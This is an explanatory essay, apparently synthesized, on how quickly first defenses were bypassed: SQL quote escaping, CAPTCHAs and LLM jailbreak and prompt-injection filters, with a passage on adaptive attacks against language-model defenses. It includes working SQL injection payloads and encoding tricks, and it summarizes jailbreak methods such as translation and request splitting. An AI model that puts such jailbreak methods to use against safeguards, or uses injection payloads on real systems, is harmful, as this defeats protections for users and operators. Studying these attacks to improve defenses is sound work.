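# How Long First Defenses Held: SQL Escaping, CAPTCHAs, Spam Filters, Adversarial Examples and Jailbreak Filters

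## What counts as a first fix, and what it means for one to hold

A first fix is the earliest defense that people widely propose or deploy against a new kind of attack on computer systems. First fixes tend to be quick to build, and someone usually claims at the time that the problem is easy or nearly solved. Five cases between 1998 and 2026 have public records detailed enough to follow. Programmers tried to stop SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, by neutralizing quotation marks. Websites set puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep programs from opening accounts in bulk. Programmers and mail providers built spam filters. Machine-learning researchers tried to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. Since 2022, AI developers have put filters around language models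 to stop jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a user help the developer trained the model to refuse. In prompt injection, hidden instructions in a web page or an email make the model act against its user's interests.

Five cases like these are useful evidence of how defenses fail, but we cannot estimate a failure rate from them, because people remember and write up broken defenses far more often than sound ones.

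An invented case illustrates the pattern. A concert-ticket site finds that scalpers' programs are buying out its shows. An engineer adds a rule that refuses any internet address ordering more than six tickets in an hour. She replays last month's 2,000 scalper orders and finds that the rule would have stopped 1,980 of them. The site's managers tell the bands that scalping is over. Nine days later a scalper spreads the same orders over forty rented addresses and gets every ticket.

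### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same weakness. Ordering at full speed from one address and ordering slowly from forty belong to the same class because both exploit the fact that the site cannot distinguish forty customers from one customer with forty addresses. The engineer stopped one attack in this class, but the managers thought the whole class had been stopped.

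How to classify attacks depends partly on the purpose of the classification. According to the OECD, the US standards agency NIST sorts attacks on AI systems by the property of the system that the attacker means to violate, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge of the learning process. A threat model is a defender's written assumptions of this kind for one particular defense, covering what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

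*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say what would count as a failure. An attack must also stay within the threat model to count as breaking the defense. If researchers claim to protect images against changes below a certain size, someone who fools the classifier with a bigger change has not broken the defense, though they may have shown that it is of little practical use. The ticket engineer never wrote a threat model, but her rule implies one in which the scalper has a single address.

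Security engineers have worked for well over a century from the standard assumption that, in the mathematician Claude Shannon's words, "the enemy knows the system." In January 1883, Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must rest on the choice of key alone and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

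Kerckhoffs had a practical reason: an army has to give its code tables to many officers, and the enemy can capture a set in any battle. Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, in a 1975 paper that Levchenko (2017) reproduces for students in *CSE 127*. They conceded in a footnote that some people, especially those used to military security, would hide the design anyway to make breaking in harder.

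Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a fresh random number, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The six-ticket limit would make a poor secret, since anyone can learn it by ordering more tickets until the site rejects the order.

An attacker who knows the design can also look for its exceptions, so a good average result is no longer reassuring. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would almost certainly miss the flaw, since they have just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure. An attacker who finds the failure once can repeat it at will. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that ordinary use does not expose such flaws either, because ordinary users do not attempt access they are not supposed to have.

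The quantity to measure for a classifier f is E[max L(f(x′), y)], where L is how wrong the classifier's answer is when the true label is y. The maximum is over every altered input x′ within the permitted distance of an original x, and E averages over the originals. Without the maximum, this is the ordinary average error, which a few hundred random samples estimate well. The maximum is usually too hard to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it by attacking as hard as they can. A weak attack underestimates the maximum and makes a defense look stronger than it is.

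### Testing a defense

The engineer's replay of old orders was a static evaluation, which tests a defense against a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. The scalper's use of forty addresses was an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defense it had to beat.

Fixed attacks and attacks adapted to a defense can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defenses for language models with methods tuned to each, and got through most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced those defenses had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on a small open model, where the defenses that did best against fixed injections let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

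A fixed attack's low success rate may not be due to the defense. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections to suit the defense, also ran a fixed attack against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense in place, and the attack succeeded 0.3% of the time. Any filter in front of that model, even one that blocked nothing, would have scored nearly perfectly against that attack.

Static tests are useful for checking that old vulnerabilities stay fixed. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts with fixed tricks, such as encoding a forbidden request or splitting it up, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. This is strong evidence about how well the models resist those tricks, but very little evidence about how they would handle a new one.

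All these figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack attempts, or of attacked test cases, in which the attacker gets the intended result. The two measures can differ widely, because many jailbreak studies count a forbidden request as a success if any of several tries works. If each try is independent and works with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries with the same attack and model.

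A person or program also has to judge what counts as success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% when they only checked for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when they used a language model to assess whether the answer was specific and convincing. They examined 50 responses selected from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

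Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies commonly compare these rates carelessly, much as if a medical trial compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

The attack success rate also doesn't reflect the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs that a defense wrongly blocks. On the ticket site, these might come from students in a dormitory whose 300 residents share one internet address. Any defense can reduce attack success to zero by blocking everyone, so both rates are needed to judge it. *AutoDojo* found that two filters against prompt injection cut the usefulness of AI agents by a quarter to a half because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. The red-team study of Fable 5, an Anthropic language model, found that much of the model's apparent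 robustness to adaptive search came from declining to engage at all.

### What the defender claimed

The ticket site's managers said that scalping was over. The engineer could have said only that her rule stopped 99% of last month's orders, and a more cautious colleague might have said that scalpers would now have to rent addresses. All three claims are about the same rule, but the forty-address attack disproves only the managers' claim.

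To call a problem trivial or solved is to say that no attack will work, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that no observation can establish this, because years without a successful attack may mean only that nobody has found the way in. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Since a single bypass disproves a claim this strong, it should be graded by the strictest standard.

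If a paper reports that almost no attacks succeeded in its tests, that report stays true after somebody breaks the defense. The break disproves the conclusion that the defense would also work outside the tests, which sometimes the researchers drew themselves and sometimes only their readers did. Researchers who break defenses often distinguish the test results from that conclusion. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) searched harder for ways past several jailbreak defenses than the papers introducing them had, and explicitly does not present its results as a correction of those papers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which built attacks on thirteen defenses, allows that some of the underlying techniques may still make models more robust.

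The most modest claim is that a defense only raises the attacker's cost. Abadi's *Moderately Hard Memory Bound Functions* describes one such proposal against spam, in which the sender's computer must perform a moderately hard calculation for each message. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but someone writing to ten million strangers might give up. By design, anyone willing to do the computation can get through. The blogger whmurray (2010), in *effective security*, calls a mechanism effective if an attack costs more than success is worth. By that standard, a bypass shows that a defense failed only if the bypass cost no more than success was worth.

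Claims about how much effort an attack takes can still mean little. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. whmurray concedes a deeper problem, that defenders never really know the minimum effort needed to break a mechanism because they do not know all the ways it can fail.

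Kerckhoffs had already rejected a version of the cost claim, made by some authorities, that a field cipher need only resist for three or four hours because most orders are stale by then. He found the argument plausible at first sight, but some messages matter for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Also, once the enemy has worked out the key from one message, it can instantly read every later message in that key. This second objection also applies to most attacks on software, where one person does the work of finding the attack and everyone else copies it.

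A fair grade for each of the five cases therefore depends on what its designers claimed, and some of them expected attackers to win. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) harshly criticizes static testing but still credits many designers with candor. CaMeL's designers published indirect ways of leaking information past their own defense against prompt injection. If a designer says that a filter will cost attackers money for a year, and it does, the filter counts as having held.

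### Three clocks

How long a defense lasted can also mean three different things. Time to first bypass runs from a defense's publication or deployment to the first public demonstration that beats it. Time to routine exploitation runs until attackers regularly use a bypass. Time to withdrawal runs until the defense's operators remove or replace it.

Someone first bypassed the ticket site's rule after nine days. Five months in, a $30 program was on sale that let any scalper spread orders over rented addresses. The site still kept the rule for six years, because it cost almost nothing to run and turned away the crudest programs. The rule was a near-total failure when judged by time to first bypass, but by time to withdrawal it outlasted most of the site's other code.

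Real gaps can be just as uneven. Phf, a directory program that came with two web servers of the 1990s, filtered what users typed to stop them from slipping in commands, but the filter missed the newline character. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on 5 February 1996, and advisories with corrections followed within weeks. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) counted the break-ins that victims reported to the CERT Coordination Center. There were few until an attack script appeared in June. The count climbed steeply in August, and break-ins continued through November 1998. The totals are too low because victims chose whether to report, but the order of events is clear enough to show that most of the known damage came after a correction existed, once the script had made skill unnecessary.

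A long wait before the first bypass is weaker evidence of a defense's quality than it seems. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) followed 700 releases of 38 popular software packages and found a median of 110 days between release and the first publicly reported exploitable flaw. In 62% of releases, the time from release to the first flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. If quality determined these times, the first flaw should come quickly, because the easy ones are still there to find. Clark and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with new software, which plausibly also delays the first bypass of a new defense.

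Late withdrawal needs similar caution, because operators also keep defenses that nobody has got round to deleting. If nobody had beaten a defense by December 2026, its age at that point is only a minimum for how long it will hold.

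## Escaping quotes against SQL injection, from 1998

Most websites keep their data in a database, and most databases take instructions in a language called SQL. An instruction that asks for data is a query. Suppose a public library lets members look up their loans by surname. The site's program contains a half-written query, pastes in whatever the visitor types, and sends the result to the database. For a member called Baker, it sends this:

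```
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE surname = 'Baker'
```

The single quotation marks show where the surname starts and stops. For a member called O'Brien, the same program produces a broken query:

```
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The database takes the apostrophe for the closing quotation mark. It reads the surname as O, tries to interpret the leftover letters as more SQL, and returns an error. The usual repair is to double the apostrophe, because SQL treats two in a row as one ordinary apostrophe inside the text:

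```
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE surname = 'O''Brien'
```

Programmers call this escaping, which means rewriting special characters so that the database treats them as plain text.

An attacker can use a quotation mark to change the query deliberately, as O'Brien did by accident. *SQL Injection Attacks by Example* introduces the subject with the input `anything' OR 'x'='x`. If a visitor types this, the library's query selects every loan where the surname is "anything" or where x equals x. Since x always equals x, the visitor gets a list of every loan. If the program doubles the quotation marks first, the database searches for the whole input as a surname and finds no match.

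### The *Phrack* article

Security researchers usually credit the first public account of SQL injection to rain.forest.puppy, whose *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (1998) appeared in issue 54 of the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day. Most of the article covers other holes in Microsoft's web software, but its section on databases explains that Microsoft SQL Server 6.5 would run two commands sent one after the other, so a visitor could "piggyback" a second command on the one the programmer had written. The extra command used the web page's existing, logged-in connection to the database, so the visitor didn't need a password and firewalls didn't block the attack.

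A colleague of rain.forest.puppy had reported this to Microsoft. According to the article, the company replied that it was not a problem and required no action. Only one side of that exchange is on record. Microsoft may have meant that SQL Server was working as designed, which was true. Running commands in batches was a feature, and the server could not detect that part of a batch had come from a stranger.

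The article's one paragraph of advice on protection tells programmers to put quotation marks around all text that comes from a visitor and double any single quotation marks inside it, and claims that "this protects everything." The next sentence tells them to check that anything meant to be a number consists of digits. The paragraph then gives some advice about switching off dangerous server functions. The author's preferred option, which follows, was to stop building SQL out of visitors' text and instead call stored procedures, which are queries saved in the database beforehand, and pass the visitor's input to them as parameters.

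Taken alone, "this protects everything" was false when it was printed, and the article itself contains the counterexample. Microsoft's IDC files, a simple format for web pages that draw on a database, already doubled quotation marks automatically. That did nothing for numbers, because SQL doesn't put quotation marks around numbers. If the library looks up loans by card number and a visitor types `5512 OR 1=1`, the query becomes:

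```
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE card = 5512 OR 1=1
```

The visitor's text contains no quotation mark, so doubling quotation marks has no effect, and the database again returns every loan. IDC files gave programmers no way to check numbers, so rain.forest.puppy told readers to move to ASP, a newer Microsoft format that did no escaping itself but let programmers write their own checks.

The first public recommendation of quote-doubling and the first public bypass appeared in the same article, so by the strictest measure the defense lasted no time at all. That measure is harsh on the author. In context, "everything" most plausibly means every piece of text between quotation marks, and the advice as a whole, including the check on numbers, would have stopped all the attacks the article describes. The advice also included the approach that security engineers still recommend. The phrase is a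 better example of advice losing its conditions when it becomes a slogan than of an expert getting the problem wrong.

In February 2000, the author described in *How I hacked PacketStorm* how he got into a well-known archive of security tools by injecting SQL through its forum software, wwwthreads.

### How escaping kept failing

For years, programmers kept forgetting that doubling quotation marks doesn't protect numeric inputs. An early paper on the website of the security firm NCC Group analyzes code written to demonstrate the safe way to call a stored procedure. The code doubles the quotation marks in a username, a password and a user level, then pastes all three into one line of SQL. The user level is a number with no quotation marks around it, so an attacker can type a digit, a semicolon and a command to shut down the server. The programmer had followed the 1998 advice to use a stored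 procedure but not the advice to pass the input as parameters, and only the parameters would have helped.

By 2002 researchers had also described a failure that involves two queries, which they call second-order injection. An attacker registers under a name that contains a quotation mark. The program correctly escapes the name by doubling the mark, but the database stores only a single mark, because the doubling is just SQL notation. Later, another part of the program fetches the name and pastes it into a new query, such as one that changes the user's password. The programmer didn't escape it there, because it comes from the site's own database and looks trustworthy. If the attacker chose the name well, the second query changes the administrator's password. A program therefore has to escape text every time it builds a query, even if it escaped the same text before.

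The next failure depended on how computers store letters. Many programs escape a quotation mark by putting a backslash in front of it, and PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, had a function called addslashes that did this. It worked through the text one byte at a time. But GBK, an encoding for Chinese, uses two bytes for most characters, and the second byte can have the same value as a backslash. In January 2006 the PHP developer Chris Shiflett showed what follows:

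| Stage | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends | BF 27 | a stray byte, then a quotation mark |
| addslashes produces | BF 5C 27 | the stray byte, a backslash, a quotation mark |
| The database, reading GBK, finds | BF5C 27 | one Chinese character, then a bare quotation mark |

The backslash becomes part of a Chinese character, so the quotation mark works as if it had never been escaped. The attack worked only over database connections that used GBK or a similar encoding, which most Western sites did not use. In UTF-8, today's usual encoding, no valid multibyte character contains the backslash byte. Even so, Invicti, which sells web security scanners, still warns PHP programmers that escaping can fail with multibyte encodings.

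### Magic quotes

PHP's designers had tried to automate escaping with a setting called magic quotes. Before the programmer's code ran, it put a backslash in front of every quotation mark in a visitor's input. PHP shipped with the setting on, mainly to protect beginners who had never heard of SQL injection.

The setting used the same rule as addslashes, so it had all the weaknesses described above. Another weakness was that PHP added the backslashes before it could know where the text was going. Microsoft SQL Server doesn't treat a backslash as an escape character, so the setting gave no protection there. Emails and web pages didn't need the backslashes but got them anyway, and for years websites displayed names like O\'Brien. Programmers who also escaped the text themselves ended up with two layers of backslashes. Whoever ran the server could switch the setting off, so the same program might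 have some protection on one machine and none on another.

PHP's developers advised against magic quotes from 2009 and removed the feature in version 5.4, released in March 2012. It had been in use for more than a decade, although an explanation of why escaping quotation marks doesn't protect numbers had been public since 1998. The delay is little evidence of how well the feature worked, because thousands of programs depended on it and removing it left those with no other safeguards unprotected.

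### Why parameterized queries work

Every attack so far has exploited a disagreement. The program that escapes the text has to predict how the database will read it, and the attacker looks for a case where the prediction is wrong. Parameterized queries, also called prepared statements, make the prediction unnecessary. They work in this order:

1. The program sends the query with a placeholder where the visitor's text would go: `SELECT title FROM loans WHERE surname = ?`
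2. The database parses it, which means working out its grammar. It finds a request for titles from the loans table with one condition, that the surname must equal some value it doesn't have yet.
3. The program sends the value separately.
4. The database compares that value with each surname in the table.

The database has already parsed the query when the visitor's text arrives, so it treats a quotation mark in the text as an ordinary character to compare. O'Brien can look up his loans without anyone doubling the apostrophe in his name. If a visitor types `anything' OR 'x'='x`, the database searches for a member with that surname. The defense doesn't use a list of dangerous characters, so an attacker gains nothing by finding one that the designer forgot. It works because SQL's grammar lets the database separate commands from data, which nobody has yet managed for language model prompts.

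PHP's manual recommends parameters as the easiest and safest method but warns that they aren't enough on their own. A placeholder can only stand for data, not for table or column names, because the database needs those names to parse the query. If the library lets visitors choose which column to sort by, the program has to put the column's name directly into the query text, and the manual advises accepting only names from a fixed list. Second-order injection also remains possible if a programmer uses parameters to store a name but then pastes it into a later query.

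Some libraries only imitate parameterized queries. *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements* (hashkitten, July 2025) examines PDO, one of the most common ways for PHP programs to connect to databases. With MySQL, PDO by default escapes the data, pastes it into the query, and sends the database one finished string instead of sending the query and data separately. This is much what a careful programmer would have done in 1998, so code that looks like a parameterized query still relies on escaping.

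To do this, PDO has to find the placeholders, which are marked by question marks. Because a question mark can also occur inside a comment or quoted text, PDO uses its own small SQL parser, which sometimes reads a query differently from the database. In hashkitten's main example, a site lets visitors choose a column. The programmer has put the column's name between backticks, the quotation marks that MySQL uses for names, and correctly doubled any backticks inside it. The attacker asks for a column whose name contains a question mark and a null byte, a character with the value zero. At the null byte, PDO's parser stops treating the name as quoted, and it then treats the question mark as a placeholder. PDO therefore inserts the attacker's other input into the middle of the column name. It escapes the quotation marks in that input but not the backticks, which are the dangerous characters inside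 a column name.

The problem was worse in versions of PHP before 8.4, which used one parser, modelled on MySQL, for every kind of database. That parser always treated a backslash before a quotation mark as an escape. PostgreSQL, another widely used database, normally does not. hashkitten found that with emulation switched on, a PostgreSQL query could be open to injection when the programmer escaped one value with PDO's own function and used a placeholder for the other, although either method alone would have been safe.

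This flaw is serious but narrow. It affects only queries that mix placeholders with text that a visitor controls, and it disappears if the programmer turns emulation off. hashkitten had first set the problem as a puzzle at a hacking competition, where only one team solved it. Escaping has clearly held up far better when a library maintained by a few experts does it in one place than when thousands of programmers do it by hand.

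A flaw in Drupal, a system for running websites, shows another way to lose the benefit of parameters. Grobshäuser, Gervot and Williamson (2026), in *Keys to the Kingdom*, explain that Drupal's code for PostgreSQL used placeholders and sent visitors' values separately, but built each placeholder's name partly from the labels on a list. The programmers had assumed these labels would be 0, 1, 2 and so on. A visitor to the login page could submit a list with other labels, and Drupal copied them into the query before the database parsed it. The fix added seven lines that renumber the list. Attackers didn't need an account to use the flaw, and Stefani (2026), in *Drupal Core SQL Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-9082)*, notes that Drupal had confirmed attempts to exploit it.

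### An escaping flaw in 2025

Nineteen years after the addslashes case, Rapid7 researcher Stephen Fewer found a closely related, previously unreported flaw in PostgreSQL's own escaping functions. Rapid7, a security company, was studying a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that attackers had recently exploited. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) reports that in every scenario the company tested, taking over the BeyondTrust product required the PostgreSQL flaw as well.

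The second flaw involved malformed characters. An attacker sends a byte that marks the start of a two-byte character in UTF-8, followed by a quotation mark. The escaping function treats the two bytes as one character and doesn't escape the quotation mark. PostgreSQL's command-line program, psql, doesn't treat them as one character, so the quotation mark still works. The flaw was unusually serious because psql also has its own commands, including one that runs any program on the machine. An attacker who could run that command controlled the server as well as the database.

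PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) lists four affected escaping functions but says the attack works only if an application feeds their output to psql, a tool mainly for people typing commands by hand. Ordinary websites send their queries by another route. The flaw affected all five supported versions of PostgreSQL, and the developers fixed them on 13 February 2025, 17 days after Rapid7 first contacted them. BeyondTrust's own patch of December 2024 had blocked the attack on its products without fixing the underlying flaw.

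People connect this flaw with the intrusion at the US Treasury Department. In December 2024 the Treasury disclosed that hackers had reached its workstations through BeyondTrust's service, and it blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. Hive Pro's *PostgreSQL Flaw CVE-2025-1094 Joins BeyondTrust Zero-Day in Stealthy Attacks* attributes the exploitation of BeyondTrust's flaws to a group called Silk Typhoon. The attackers probably used the PostgreSQL flaw too. A message in Openwall's mailing-list archive (2025) includes it in what the writers "believe to be the original exploit chain." But this inference comes from Rapid7's tests of which attacks work, not from a copy of the attackers' code.

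### Where SQL injection stands now

MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues software flaws for the US government, ranks types of weakness each year by how often they occur and how much harm they can do. SQL injection came second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from third. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* page still linked to that edition in late October 2026. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, ranks broader categories and revises its list only every few years. Injection of all kinds came fifth in its 2025 edition, down from third in 2021 and first in 2017.

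The two rankings disagree about the direction partly because they count different things. OWASP's category also includes attacks that inject scripts into web pages, and a category can fall in the ranking when others rise past it. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports almost 1,000 more SQL injection records than in the year before. But the total number of recorded flaws also grew, and the organizations that publish the records labelled 67% of them by type, up from 53%, so some of the increase comes from better labelling. Nobody counts the queries that programmers write safely, so we can't tell from these figures whether a given query is more or less likely to be open to injection than in 2005.

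SQL injection is one of the mistakes that people find most often in software, but it is a much smaller part of what attackers are known to use. Only four of the SQL injection flaws in MITRE's 2025 data were in the catalogue of flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knows attackers have used, compared with 20 of the flaws that let an attacker run operating-system commands. SQL injection is also absent from MITRE's (2025) separate list of the ten weaknesses most common among exploited flaws.

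SQL injection is still common enough to cause trouble. In August 2026 CISA added a flaw in Metabase, a data-analysis tool, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw had let attackers without an account become administrators and take data, according to SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). In October attackers were using an SQL injection flaw in a product that manages company networks, according to The Hacker News' *Arista Warns of Critical VeloCloud SQL Injection Zero-Day Exploited in Attacks* (2026). A month later The Hacker News' *WHMCS SQL Injection Could Expose Customer Data and Admin Password Hashes* (2026) covered another in WHMCS, which web-hosting companies use for billing. A flaw in Django, a framework for building websites, followed on 2 December. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-132092* (2026) rates its severity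 at 9.8 out of 10 and reports no known exploitation at that point.

### Why the cure didn't finish the job

Programmers kept escaping quotes partly because many of them had no better defense in 1998. Readers of *Phrack* who used Microsoft's database could pass parameters to stored procedures. MySQL, the free database that most PHP sites used, didn't support prepared statements until version 4.1 in 2004. By then PHP programmers had written, or copied from tutorials, a huge amount of code that relied on escaping. PHP kept its original MySQL functions, which couldn't pass parameters, until the end of 2015.

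Converting old code is slow because it can't be done with a single patch. A large application may contain thousands of queries, and an attacker needs only one that the programmers missed. The missed ones tend to be in obscure parts of the code, like the Drupal code that existed only to make PostgreSQL ignore letter case the way MySQL does.

Defaults matter at least as much. Pasting text into a query is the first thing a beginner thinks of, and it works until somebody types an apostrophe. No error message warns that the query is dangerous. Magic quotes made this worse by hiding even the errors caused by names like O'Brien, so a programmer could work for years without learning of the danger. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, a 2001 paper for the Black Hat security conference, Litchfield already blamed a lack of understanding, or complete ignorance of the problem, for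 flaws that he found all too common.

Software companies have less excuse for not knowing about such flaws 25 years later. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes an August 2026 CISA report, which found that 41.5% of the flaws in the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been in MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019. In 2007, MITRE had proposed the term "unforgivable vulnerabilities" for well-documented mistakes with an obvious and trivial attack. CISA blames the culture of software companies for the persistence of these flaws, and wants the companies to eliminate whole types of flaw instead of leaving customers to install patches forever. It has been asking for this for years, and Zorz notes that too many vendors have moved too slowly.

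CISA's explanation is probably right for companies that still paste visitors' text into queries, but it fits PDO and Drupal less well. Their programmers knew about SQL injection and had built the recommended defense into their code, yet visitors' text still reached the parser.

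## CAPTCHAs against automated sign-ups, from 2000

A programmer can keep a database from confusing data with commands by sending them separately, but a website that gives away free accounts has no comparable way to tell programs from people. A program filling in the sign-up form sends the same text a person would. Around 2000, pornography companies and others were using programs called bots to open thousands of free Yahoo email accounts a minute and send junk mail from them, as Mori and Malik (2003) recount in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*.

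Online polls had the same weakness. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for Carnegie Mellon thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

To block automated sign-ups, websites could set visitors a task that people find easy and programs can't do. The search engine AltaVista was already showing slightly distorted letters to anyone who submitted a page to its index, and one of its designers later reported that this had cut junk submissions by more than 95%. In 2000 a group at Carnegie Mellon named such tests CAPTCHAs, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart." Yahoo adopted one of the group's designs.

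### The "win-win" argument

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues borrowed their reasoning from cryptography. Nobody has proved that factoring huge numbers is hard, so cryptographers assume it is and try to show that anyone who could break a particular cipher could also factor such numbers. The Carnegie Mellon group replaced factoring with unsolved problems in artificial intelligence.

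Under their definition, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability above β, and any program that passes with probability above η would give us a solution to a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution is hard to find.

They concluded from this that CAPTCHAs were a "win-win situation," because either websites could keep bots out or someone would write a program that passed and thereby solve a useful AI problem.

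Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that many AI researchers expected programs to solve all hard AI problems eventually. They didn't promise that any test would last, but they had two replies. First, a website can switch to a new puzzle when a program beats the old one. The program can't open accounts retroactively, whereas someone who breaks a cipher can read old messages. Second, a website can repeat the test. A program that passes 10% of the time will pass twice in a row only 1% of the time, while a person who passes 90% of the time will do so 81% of the time. Repetition can therefore turn any gap in people's favor into a large one, if people are patient enough.

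They also stated a threat model, which few inventors of first defenses do. In it, the attacker knows exactly how the test works, apart from the random choices behind each puzzle. But the model covers only attacks by programs, not attackers who hire people to solve the puzzles.

The 2003 argument allows for a program that beats a CAPTCHA, so such a program doesn't refute it. A program that wins without solving any interesting AI problem would count against it, as would an attack that needs no clever program, and both appeared within a few years.

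### EZ-Gimpy and Gimpy

Yahoo's test, EZ-Gimpy, showed one distorted English word on a noisy background. A harder version, Gimpy, showed ten words in overlapping pairs, and the visitor had to name any three.

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, two computer-vision researchers at Berkeley, attacked both with a method for comparing shapes. Their program picks points along the edges in an image and records roughly how far away, and in which direction, the other edges lie. The record for a point at the top of an R looks much the same for any R, even a bent one. On EZ-Gimpy, one version of the program worked from letters to words:

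1. It compared a few dozen points with clean images of the 26 letters, which gave 5 to 30 guesses about which letter was where.
2. It joined guesses that could be neighbors and threw out any string that wasn't in EZ-Gimpy's dictionary of 561 words.
3. It scored each remaining word by how far it had to bend clean letters to match the picture, and chose the best.

This version read 158 of 191 test images correctly, or 83%. Another version looked for whole words from the start and read 176, or 92%.

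Gimpy was harder because its letters overlap and are nearly illegible one at a time, even to people. The program looked for the first or last two letters of a word, which are usually the clearest, and used them to narrow a list of 411 possible words. After guessing one word in a pair, it erased that word's edges and tried to read the other. It named three correct words in 33% of images. Mori and Malik tested only 24 images, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. They pointed out that a one-third success rate is enough for a bot that can send thousands of requests.

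Mori and Malik's web page *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA* lists news coverage of their attack from November and December 2002, before the theory appeared in print in a 2003 paper by von Ahn and colleagues. That paper mentions an early version of the attack that passed about 80% of the time. The first bypass therefore took about two years at most. By 2004, Moy and colleagues had raised the success rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*.

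Breaking Yahoo's test advanced AI somewhat. Mori and Malik used general methods for recognizing objects and published the work as computer vision. But their program relied heavily on the short dictionary, and von Ahn and colleagues conceded that nobody had proved that a program able to pass Yahoo's test could read other kinds of distorted text.

### Cutting words into letters

Most programs that read distorted text first find where each letter starts and stops, and then recognize the letters one by one. The second step turned out to be easier. In 2005 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft found that neural networks recognized single distorted letters better than people did. Designers responded by making the letters harder to separate, either drawing arcs across them or pushing them together until they touched.

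Microsoft's sign-up test relied on arcs, and its designers wanted programs to pass no more than once in 10,000 attempts. In 2008 Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad of Newcastle University separated all eight letters correctly in 92% of images. A program that then recognized each letter 95% of the time would pass 0.92 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 61% of the time, about 6,000 times the designers' limit.

The same two researchers had earlier used an even simpler method to beat a set of tests from Captchaservice.org. The distortion moved each letter's pixels around but hardly changed how many there were, so their program could identify most letters by counting their pixels. AI researchers learned little from this. The result doesn't contradict the 2003 theory, which requires a proof linking the test to a hard problem. But the CAPTCHAs that websites used rarely came with such a proof, so breaking them didn't bring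 the promised benefit to AI.

In 2011 Elie Bursztein, Matthieu Martin and John Mitchell of Stanford tested a program on text CAPTCHAs from 15 popular websites. They considered a CAPTCHA broken if the program passed at least 1% of the time, and 13 of the 15 were broken by that standard. The program passed 70% of the time on the game company Blizzard's CAPTCHA, 43% on eBay's and 25% on Wikipedia's. It never passed Google's own CAPTCHA or reCAPTCHA, where the letters were too crowded for it to separate.

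ReCAPTCHA began at Carnegie Mellon in 2007, and Google bought it two years later. It showed visitors two words, one of which text-recognition software had failed to read in a scanned book or newspaper. The visitor's answer to the other word served as the test, and the answer to the scanned word helped digitize the text.

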